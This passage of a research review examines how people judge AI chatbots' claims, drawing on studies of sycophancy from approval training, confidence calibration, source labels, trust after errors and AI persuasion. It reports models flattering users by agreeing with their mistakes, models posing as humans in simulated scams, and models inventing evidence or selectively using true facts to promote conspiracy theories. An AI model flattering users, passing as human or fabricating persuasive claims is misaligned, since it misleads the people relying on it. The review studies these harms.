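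Suppose a user believes something false, and before training the model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. If agreeing answers score one point higher than corrections and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement, 3 to 7, by e (about 2.7), and the model then agrees 54% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time. If corrections score one point higher instead, agreement falls to about 14% at β = 1. A model that never agreed with the falsehood before training will still never agree with it afterward, because its odds of agreement start at zero.

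For each of many questions containing a user's mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches produced more agreement on those questions and less on the rest. They conjecture that the bias toward agreement is worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer, since that person may share the misconception.

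Models often agree with users on personal questions, where no fact settles whether the user is right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than other people did. The 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues tested models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models said the poster wasn't at fault in 51% of cases. By Bayes' rule, even if the models also reassured everyone who was in the right, hearing "you did nothing wrong" should raise a person's confidence that they were in the right from 50% to no more than about 66%.

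In one of the preprint's experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight rounds, those with the sycophantic one were more certain that they had been right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. People therefore trusted the chatbot more when it agreed with them, without evidence that its advice was good, and approval training relies on ratings of this kind.

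A model's flattery is sometimes discovered later, and the threat to the company's reputation leads it to act. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become excessively flattering. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) mentions this episode alongside earlier evidence that raters prefer answers matching a user's beliefs. But flattery that blatant is easy to spot from a single screenshot. When a model sides with a user only slightly too often, no single answer gives the user grounds to complain.

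### Stated confidence and accuracy

Confidence would be a good cue if it rose and fell with accuracy. A source is calibrated if, say, 45% of the claims it makes with 45% confidence are right. The 2025 paper *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* tested five commercial models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' use of words such as "certainly" or "possibly" ranged from matching accuracy perfectly to sounding more assured on wrong answers. A user can't tell from a model's wording whether its confidence tracks its accuracy.

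The same paper describes a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the source. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its answers, and never declined to answer. Readers could therefore have learned little from its confidence. Even if every hedge fell on a wrong answer, 59.5 of every 100 answers were wrong and unhedged, while 33 were right. An unhedged answer thus had at most a 36% chance of being right, compared with 33% for all answers. This is close to the invented machine in the Bayes example, though the chatbot was unusually bad at this task.

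Sometimes a model's wording doesn't reflect its internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) compared how assertive models' explanations were with the models' internal certainty about their answers and found almost no correlation (0.064). Readers' ratings of assertiveness agreed fairly well with the researchers' automatic measure (a correlation of 0.55), so readers were noticing differences in tone that were almost unrelated to the model's certainty.

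People's words are imprecise too. Listeners take "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance, and speakers also hedge to be polite to a boss. These figures show that a model's confident wording can be a poor guide, but we can't conclude that it is always poorer than a person's without testing people and models on the same questions.

### Advertisers, politicians and answer keys

Approval has always selected human persuaders as well. Companies test slogans and keep the ones that sell, and parties choose candidates who sound sure of themselves. If only confident candidates reach the ballot, voters can learn about as little from their confidence as from the machine's fluency in the example. The problem is therefore not peculiar to machines. But a politician has rivals who will search her speeches for mistakes and publish them before the next election, so later discovery still has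 some effect on her. People have also learned to discount advertising. A more useful comparison is with the doctor, colleague or friend whom a user might otherwise have asked, since nobody chose a friend's every sentence for how well it would be received.

A stronger objection is that developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, and this does reduce misleading output. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on whether answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled judges far less often. The benefit may also carry over to other subjects. Liang and colleagues found that models trained on the outcomes of simulated shopping trips also did somewhat better on general tests of truthfulness, while those trained on immediate verdicts did no better or slightly worse than before.

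However, a model can become right more often without sounding any different when it is wrong. In Bayes' rule, training on correct answers mainly raises the prior odds, meaning the odds that an answer is correct before the user considers how confident it sounds. By 2026, training has raised those odds so far on many technical questions that it is usually sensible to accept the answers readily. For confidence to help users tell right answers from wrong ones, training also has to change how often wrong answers sound confident.

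Developers can do this by penalizing confident errors, as some now do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 3. An answer with probability q of being right earns q − 3(1 − q) on average, which is positive only if q is above 75%. Training on such scores favours saying "I don't know" below that point. If a model then sounded confident in 90% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones, a confident tone would multiply the odds that an answer was right by 2.25. A hearer who gave the answer a 50% chance of being right should then raise that to 69%. That is less than the 80% for people in the example, but far more than 51%.

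Penalizing confident mistakes requires a grader who knows the answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) offers a proof that a supervisor who has limited capacity to check and sees only a model's text can't distinguish an honest system from one that fabricates plausibly. It proposes that systems also export signals that the model can't independently control. The proof hardly applies where an answer key exists, because the grader then has more than the text to go on. A developer can penalize a confident mistake about the boiling point of ethanol, but when someone asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother, the score still depends on how good the answer seems to the person or model judging it.

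## How people judge the same words from a machine and from a person

A machine's fluency and confidence may be poor signs that what it says is true, but this harms readers only if they rely on those signs as they would with a person. People might already discount what machines tell them. Researchers can test this by giving two groups the same text and telling one group that an AI wrote it and the other that a person did. Any difference in how the groups judge the text then comes from what they believe about its source.

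### Two predictions

Maynard expects people to accept more from a chatbot than from a person, because a chatbot shows none of the signs that normally raise doubt, so people lower their guard.

Hugo Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) implies, by contrast, that a speaker with no reputation and nothing at stake should persuade people less, because people have fewer reasons to change their minds. Mercier argues that human communication became more open over evolutionary time because hearers got better at evaluating what they heard. Their oldest habit is to keep what they already believe, and they depart from it when they recognize a competent speaker or follow a good argument. Without such a reason, or when they are too tired to think about it, they fall back on the old habit and become more stubborn. For example, attempts to "brainwash" prisoners by wearing them down changed very few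 minds.

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford is relaxed about machines persuading people. He thinks that persuasion is generally hard, and that anyone a model moves in one direction will probably also encounter persuasion in the other.

Under both views, people will resist a claim they are sure is false, but a good argument can change their minds, whoever makes it. The views differ when the hearer has a weak opinion and little evidence, as with a lot of what people ask chatbots about.

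Besides discrimination, experimenters have measured stated trust (how reliable people say a source is) and persuasion (how far people's opinions or choices move). A person can say she distrusts a source and still do what it recommends.

### Labels

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose policies on which few people hold firm views. Each of 1,601 Americans read one message, which was labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or left unlabelled. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

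Readers who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. At the lower end of that interval, the AI label removed about three-tenths of the message's effect. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they would share it. People had noticed the labels, since 95% of those with the AI label and 89% of those with the human label believed it. The AI label seemed to matter only to older readers, for whom it reduced the message's effect by about 3 points. Both labels described the author as an expert, so the experiment does not compare an expert machine with an ordinary person.

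Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) got a similar result with everyday moral questions in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas, such as whether to keep a promise to sell your uncle a laptop for $200 after finding you could get $300 online. The advice recommended either the generous or the selfish choice, and the 189 British participants believed it came either from ChatGPT or from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than those who read generous advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference. The sample was small, though, and going by the reported statistics, the two advisers' influence could differ by about ten points in either direction, nearly as much as the effect of the advice itself.

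When asked directly, the same participants did rate the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). They also thought him more trustworthy when the advice was generous.

Earlier research often found that people judged the same words more harshly when they came from a machine, and some of that penalty may reflect this gap between what people say and what they do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such experiments, describes one in which people rated a source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but thought its advice was just as good and were equally willing to use it. In another, people found an argument less persuasive when it was labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's opinion of a political message doesn't necessarily match its effect on them.

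The one clear penalty in the recent experiments comes from a study of workplace emails. Karabelnicoff and Madsen, in *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?*, recruited 308 professionals for a study at the London School of Economics and analysed the answers of 232. They excluded people who left questions unanswered, failed attention checks, or started out completely certain, which left their beliefs no room to change. Participants read email exchanges in which one employee asks another for advice, and estimated before and after reading how likely the first employee was to follow it. People had written all the emails, but half the participants saw versions signed off with "(Edited by ChatGPT)".

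This note reduced the change in belief by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 21 points for an unreliable sender and 19 for a weak argument. The effects of sender and argument were about as large with the note as without it. Readers who thought ChatGPT had been involved therefore seem to have been harder to persuade overall, but no worse at distinguishing strong arguments from weak ones. This doesn't show that they could distinguish true claims from false ones, since a strong argument can support a false claim.

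Participants in this study predicted what somebody else would do, and they may think other people are warier of AI than they are themselves. Readers could also infer from the note that a colleague who let software edit his advice may not have thought hard about it, and hold that against him without having any view about the software.

### Arguing back

In a conversation, where people can reply, believing that their partner is a machine seems to make them easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) summarizes a series of studies by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot, and others believed they were talking to another participant. In fact, a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of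 the participant's initial view. People who believed their partner was a machine argued back less and changed their minds more.

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. People answer someone they disagree with partly to change his mind, so they have less reason to answer a machine if they think it can't change its mind. But answering presumably also reminds people why they hold their own view, so those who keep quiet leave the other side's case unchallenged in their own minds.

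People lowered their guard here, but Maynard's explanation doesn't fully explain why. The same model wrote the replies under both descriptions, so fluency and polish can't account for the difference. Mercier's view fits no better, because people who think a speaker has no genuine opinion have a reason to ignore it, yet these people's views shifted further. Since there is no right answer about when to exercise, the studies can't show whether people who argue less also end up believing more falsehoods.

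Beliefs about motives may also make a machine more persuasive. An article from Stanford University (2025) describes research by Tormala and Lu, who found that people were more receptive to messages against their own position when they believed an AI had written them. People considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person. This is much closer to what Maynard had in mind, since people lower their guard because the machine seems to have no motive. One possible reason the study by Gallegos and colleagues did not find this effect is that few of their readers had a firm position for the message to oppose.

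Even in conversation, it sometimes seems to matter little whether people know they are talking to a machine. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that talking with an AI weakened belief in conspiracy theories whether or not people recognized it as an AI.

The experiments that varied the believed source measured different things:

| Study | Supposed sources | Stated trust | Persuasion | Discrimination |
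|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | expert AI or human expert | no difference in judged accuracy | no significant difference | not measured |
| Landes and colleagues | ChatGPT or a philosopher | lower for ChatGPT | no significant difference | not measured |
| Karabelnicoff and Madsen | colleague with or without ChatGPT | not measured | 7 points lower with ChatGPT, as judged by onlookers | strong and weak arguments only, no difference |
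| Tomaino | chatbot or another participant | not measured | higher for the chatbot | not measured |

Yuan, Allott and Kissine, in *Belief Revision in Human-LLM Communication*, have designed an experiment to compare how people respond to conflicting answers from an AI and a person. Participants first judge general-knowledge statements true or false. They then see the same statements again, with an answer from a generative AI and a conflicting answer from a person, and choose which to agree with. Some learn that the AI is more accurate, some that the person is, and some learn nothing about accuracy. If people use this information sensibly, a human and an AI with the same record should be equally convincing. Because every statement is either true or false, the experiment can also show whether people follow each source only when it is right or also when it is wrong. So far the researchers have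 reported only a baseline test, in which 100 people judged the statements without any advice. They plan to run the comparison with 180 people.

### Machines that pass for people

None of this applies directly when the hearer doesn't know she is dealing with a machine. In August 2026, Prada reported in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* that a chatbot had outdone humans in a simulated scam in which a fraudster befriends someone for weeks and then proposes a fake investment. The figures match those in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers told 22 people that they would spend a week texting two partners, for a study of how relationships form online. One partner was a person, and the other was a language model instructed to deny being an AI. On the seventh day each partner asked the participant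 to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model but 18% for the person. Participants also gave the model higher scores on standard scales of trust.

The victims did not know they were dealing with a machine, so the experiment does not show how people treat one they recognize. The wording also differed, since each partner wrote its own messages and the two recommended different apps. The "human scammers" in the news report were university staff with six hours of training. The sample of 22 people was very small, and the difference in app installations came to about six of them.

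A study by Gressel and colleagues shows how people interpret a machine's oddities when they take it for a person. Some participants became suspicious because their partner knew so much or was so kind, but nearly all of them decided it was human. At times the model forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, and participants accepted its apology for being forgetful. Once the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. The researchers attributed this to hindsight.

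In real scams, a person may send messages that a machine wrote. Starting in late 2024, researchers interviewed 34 people who had worked inside scam operations, and all of them said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and sent back the reply it drafted.

### After the machine gets it wrong

Labels show only how people treat an unfamiliar machine. If vigilance works, people should also trust a machine less after it makes mistakes, as they do with overconfident people in the experiments described earlier. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this.

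Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts that people tend to get wrong about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. The adviser was a language model with permission to lie, except in the last experiment, where it was sometimes another participant. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right twice, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The instructions in the first experiment warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

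| Fifth question | Share switching after 4 right answers | After 2 right, 2 wrong | After 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure, learned the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure, did not learn the answers | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Sure and correct, learned the answers | 67% | – | 21% |
| Sure and correct, did not learn the answers | 38% | – | 48% |
| Sure, learned the answers, machine adviser | 90% | 55% | – |
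| Sure, learned the answers, human adviser | 51% | 45% | – |

Without feedback, being wrong four times in a row did not reduce the machine's influence. The unreliable adviser's apparent advantage, 48% against 38%, could easily be chance. With feedback, the machine's influence fell sharply, but people who had just watched it fail four times still followed it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. Given how unsure they were, about 40% would have switched if they had been choosing at random.

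Jones and colleagues found that trust in the machine was high from the first conversation, and that people mostly kept or lost it after that. They had expected people to start out sceptical and to trust the machine more as it proved itself. In the first experiment, the always-wrong adviser won over 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. This supports the view that people accept a machine's arguments by default, at least when it is articulate and offers reasons.

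Mercier's prediction is more accurate when people hold a firm belief and the machine gives no argument. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a line from "The LLM Assistant" claiming to give the correct answer. They were, on average, 95% confident in a right answer, and only 17% abandoned it, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. A strong belief therefore protects people against a bare claim better than it does against a conversation with a machine.

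People also noticed some of the falsehoods. Among participants in the third experiment who discussed the questions without feedback, the adviser persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But rejecting a false answer didn't make them any warier of the adviser's next one. Sperber and colleagues had supposed that an implausible claim would damage a hearer's trust in its source, but here content vigilance had very little effect on source vigilance.

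Participants in the second experiment, who got no feedback, rated the always-wrong adviser as making more errors than the always-right one, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale, but followed both equally. In the first experiment, after four wrong answers with feedback, participants rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely explanations. With a human adviser the difference would matter a good deal, because dishonesty and incompetence call for different precautions.

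In their first conversation with the adviser in the first two experiments, on questions where they had felt confident, people accepted 84% of its true answers and 57% of its false ones when it disagreed with them. This works out to a d′, a measure of how well they told true answers from false ones, of about 0.8. On the fifth question of the first experiment, which they were least sure about, they accepted 76% of true answers and 82% of false ones, for a d′ of about −0.2, which is not statistically different from zero. People could partly tell when the machine was misleading them if they had some knowledge of the subject, but not if they had little.

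In the last two rows of the table, a half-wrong record lowered the machine's success by 35 points compared with a perfect one, but lowered a person's by only 6, a drop that was not significant. Earlier research on forecasting had described a similar pattern, called algorithm aversion, in which people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes often went back to a human forecaster who was doing worse. But the machine here had more trust to lose, and after two errors it still persuaded 55%, compared with 51% for a person with a perfect record.

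This comparison does not hold the words constant, because the human advisers wrote their own, much shorter messages. It also doesn't cleanly vary who people thought was advising them. Participants were told only that they had "an advisor", and although 94% of those with a machine guessed correctly, so many people took their human partner for an AI that their guesses were no better than chance. Among those with a human partner, believing it was an AI made no significant difference to how often they switched. People switched less often when the adviser argued for a falsehood than for the truth, and this difference was larger with human advisers (33% against 65%) than with machines (63% against 78%), though the gap between the two kinds of adviser could be due to chance.

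Jones and colleagues did not test whether trust returns once the errors stop. The second study by Landes and colleagues comes closest to doing so. The researchers told 490 people they were helping test an experimental system called AdviceAI, which gave half of them useful answers and the other half nonsense. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, AdviceAI suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useful advice at 38 and the nonsense at −33.

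Both versions then gave the same sensible paragraph about a moral dilemma that participants had already considered, such as the uncle and the laptop. Participants changed their answers by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale, and the adviser's record made no significant difference. After that one paragraph, the nonsensical version's rating partly recovered, from −33 to about 1.

One charitable explanation is that the participants ignored the adviser's record because they could judge the paragraph for themselves. A third study casts some doubt on this, because good reasons persuaded people no more than a recommendation without reasons, and only absurd reasons seemed to make the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each of the machine's answers separately and defer when it seems good enough. The second study had no human adviser, so we don't know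 whether people would listen again as readily to a colleague who had given absurd advice.

The two sets of results differ on whether a bad record matters. Feedback does not fully explain the difference, since anyone could see that the potted plants were bad advice. Subject matter may explain it. In the study by Jones and colleagues, the adviser had repeatedly been wrong about the same kind of question it was now answering. AdviceAI had given bad advice about teamwork and then gave sensible advice about a laptop, so people may not have held the earlier advice against it.

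### Distrust of people

People may also trust a machine more because they trust other people less. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, call this "deferred trust". They gave 55 students in Colombia 30 situations and asked whether they would turn to an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest in each one. Students chose adults in 35% of cases and AI in 28%. They mostly chose AI for factual questions, such as when the light bulb was invented, and people for moral and social ones. Students who had earlier reported less trust in priests, peers and adults were more likely to choose the AI.

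Students in this study chose among five fixed options. A student who rules out priests, peers and adults has only the two machines left, so she will choose AI more often even if she thinks no more highly of it than other students do. On average, the students trusted AI less than they trusted adults, 3.2 against 3.7. The study measured which source they would consult, not whether they would believe the answer or notice if it was wrong.

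Tormala and Lu found that people think of AI as less biased than a human. In Mercier's view, people have good reason to listen to a source they judge to be neutral. But a model trained for approval may not be neutral, since it can learn to side with its user.

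## Whether an argument can do without a trusted speaker

People who can't rely on a speaker's confidence or record can still judge her reasons. This is the check most likely to disprove the fourth premise of the argument about machines, that the checks hearers still have don't make up for the cues they have lost. If people can judge an argument without trusting its source, a language model's lack of a reputation matters little once the model gives reasons.

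### Reasons in place of trust

The possibility that an argument can do without a trusted speaker was a problem for Paul Grice's theory of meaning. If you tell a friend that you have a seashell in your pocket, his reason for believing it is that you said so. Grice thought that meaning something involves intending this kind of reliance. But someone who presents a logical proof doesn't want her hearer to believe the conclusion because she said it. "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work," Grice wrote, where U is the speaker. He mentioned the case in passing and left it unsolved.

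Sperber and colleagues explain what arguments are for with an example in which Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does but expects Andy to disagree if she just says so. She therefore points out that Steve keeps going to New York. If Andy already knew about the trips, Barbara adds only the connection, which he can judge for himself whatever he thinks of her honesty.

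Mercier and Sperber hold that people reason mainly to produce arguments for hearers who won't take their word, and to evaluate other people's arguments. This would explain why people favor evidence for what they already think. Each side gathers its own reasons and leaves the other to find the faults, which divides the work well if they disagree and both want the right answer. When nobody disagrees, the same habit makes people overconfident.

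The theory should apply to a machine's arguments too, and one experiment seems to support this. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans who each believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. Some then spent about eight minutes talking with the language model GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to change their minds, while a control group discussed something unrelated with it. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. On a 100-point scale, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first study, and by 12.3 points more in the second. The first study followed people for two months, and the drop had not shrunk by the end. Belief fell further among people who trusted AI more, but the typical estimate for people with minimal trust in it was still about 10 points.

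The journal *Science* has since attached a warning to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* reports that the researchers found they had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows into the public dataset. They say the corrected results match the originals in direction, significance and substantive size, but *Science* was still evaluating those results when it published the notice. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The effect looks sound, though the exact figures may change.

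*Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 people, compared eight versions of the conversation. The machine still reduced belief when participants knew its purpose was to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when it had to persuade people without counterevidence. We would expect these results if people were responding to reasons.

### Facts that hearers take on trust

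In another version of the story about Steve, Andy hasn't noticed the trips to New York. Sperber and colleagues say he will probably accept Barbara's word for them. So he still needs to trust her, but about the trips rather than the girlfriend. If Barbara wanted to mislead him, she could invent the trips as easily as the girlfriend, and he would be less likely to object. A hearer doesn't need to trust the speaker if the argument only connects things the hearer already knows. But if it contains a new fact, the hearer has to check it or take somebody's word for it. Arguments from chatbots tend to contain many new facts, since people often ask about things they don't know.

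Small doubts about each fact can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Suppose a chatbot says you can get a grant for a new boiler because the scheme is still open, covers your region, covers your type of boiler, allows people with your income and accepts rented homes. Each claim has a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others. You get the grant only if all five are true, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With 25 such claims, it would be 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. Chains of reasoning have the same weakness, because one false step is enough to break them. A hearer who finds every step believable may not notice how much doubt has built up.

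The result is very different when the claims are separate reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose the chatbot gives you five reasons not to eat at a restaurant, such as a failed inspection and a broken fridge, and any one of them would be enough to keep you away. The chance that all five are false is one in 100,000. If it gives you 25 reasons, two or three are probably false, but the others are still enough to keep you away.

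Both calculations assume that the claims are independent, and claims from a single model may not be. At the extreme, a source might be right about everything on 90% of topics and wrong about everything on the other 10%. All five claims about the grant would then be true 90% of the time, but all five reasons to avoid the restaurant would be false 10% of the time, so five reasons from this source would be worth no more than one. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that each additional person who holds a popular belief gives you another reason to agree only if she reached it independently.

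Giving separate reasons also lets a speaker choose which ones to mention. Suppose ten facts bear on a theory, five for it and five against, and each one doubles or halves the odds that it is true. Someone who started at 50% and learned all ten would stay at 50%. Someone who heard only the five in favour would multiply the odds by 32 and end up at 97%, without believing anything false about the facts themselves. She could not tell from those five facts that there were five others. To allow for them, she would have to suspect that the speaker was picking facts to win, which is a judgment about the source.

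### What makes a machine's argument persuasive

Much of the persuasive effect of a machine's argument seems to come from the facts in it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a 100-point scale before and after talking with a model instructed to persuade them. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each model one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing, present plenty of facts and evidence, or simply be as persuasive as possible.

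The instruction to present facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the plain instruction's 8.3. Appealing to moral values and getting people to talk first both did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. They randomized the instructions but not the number of claims, so something else about a model that tries to be factual may explain part of the association. Still, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among models that their developers had already tuned.

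To measure accuracy, they had an AI model with web search rate all 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It judged 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate:

- The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to present facts, and 78% of the time under the other instructions.
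- The researchers trained a reward model to predict which of a dozen or more possible replies would persuade people most, and used it to choose each reply. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive, and the share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.2 points.
- In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. A listener therefore heard six or seven false claims instead of about one.

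The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of producing so many claims. But these analyses tested whether falsehoods gave the models an advantage, not whether listeners gave false claims less weight than true ones.

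These results partly support Mercier and Sperber, since people responded more to evidence than to rhetorical technique. But listeners couldn't check much of that evidence during the conversation, so they had to take it on trust.

### Arguing for truth and for falsehood

If hearers can judge arguments well, a machine should be more persuasive when it argues for the truth, because the truth usually has better evidence behind it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes the opposite possibility, that a persuader willing to deceive is more persuasive because it can search for whatever people find most plausible, whether or not it is true. One test is whether models can persuade people toward either side of the same question.

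In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. The first three experiments used GPT-4o. In the fourth, each participant talked to one of four newer models, which were allowed to invent evidence.

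| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | When arguing against it | Share of false claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

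In the first two rows, people moved about as far toward a falsehood as away from one, which is what we would see if they couldn't tell good arguments from bad. Participants in both experiments even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger. The one sign that the truth had an advantage came from the first experiment, where 16% of those who heard the case against the theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

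This was a hard test of content vigilance because the researchers accepted only people who put their belief between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale, so participants' own knowledge hadn't settled the question. People with firmer knowledge would probably do better, as they did when Jones and colleagues had an adviser argue for wrong answers. Participants who trusted AI more still moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while those who used AI often moved less.

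Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to argue against them roughly unchanged. In about 15% of conversations it never really argued for the theory, and it often ended up arguing against it as it laid out the facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard model's effect. The truth therefore gained an advantage because the speaker was restricted, not because the audience judged the arguments better. GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, mostly ignored its instructions to promote the theories. It lowered belief by 14 points even when told to raise it, and only 3.6% of its claims were false.

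The restricted GPT-4o still persuaded some people of falsehoods, largely with true statements. It could pick out suggestive facts, leave out context, or pair two true claims so that they implied a false one. Costello and colleagues call this "paltering". Paltering works like the example in which a hearer learns five of ten facts.

The researchers also tested whether the effect could be reversed. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory read a notice that the AI had probably given them false information, then talked to a second AI that rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The second AI may have given better reasons, but the notice had also warned participants about the first one, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from judging the arguments.

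Participants were more careful with what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. After hearing the case against a theory, the share willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. When the model was instructed to argue for the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok. It fell by about 21 points with GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory anyway. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more cautious about sharing claims that could be false, and they cite earlier findings that sharing falsehoods harms a person's reputation. A machine with no reputation may change what people believe more easily than what they repeat, because people who repeat a claim put their own reputations at risk.

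### Checking claims during a conversation

Costello and colleagues conclude that people cannot check whether claims are true in the middle of a conversation, and their figures show why. In the second experiment, GPT-4o wrote an average of about 1,250 words per conversation, and the median conversation lasted 5.7 minutes. At an ordinary speed of around 240 words a minute, reading the replies would take more than five of those minutes. The newer models wrote about 2,580 words in conversations with a median length of 9.6 minutes, so many participants must have skimmed.

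In that experiment, GPT-4o also made an average of 12.6 checkable claims relevant to the theory per conversation. Checking them at two minutes each would have taken about 25 minutes. Participants wrote only about 120 words each. Mercier and Sperber's division of labour depends on each side looking for faults in what the other says, but GPT-4o produced ten times as much as the participants did.

More time would not help a hearer who had nothing to check the claims against. Kubsch points out that the hearer needs some knowledge that a false claim would contradict, though she doesn't need to know the answer already. A misconception can make true claims look wrong and false ones look right. Kubsch adds that a hearer who checked everything would be repeating the work that the AI was supposed to save her.

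Sources she can open would help with time and volume, because she could check claims after the conversation and wouldn't have to check them all. If she checked three random claims from one of the most persuasive conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, where 29.7% of the claims were inaccurate, the chance that at least one was inaccurate would be 1 − 0.703³, or about 65%. Unlike the model, a source such as a statistics office or a scientific journal also has a lasting name and a record, and can lose its standing by publishing errors. She would then be trusting the office for the number and judging the rest of the argument herself.

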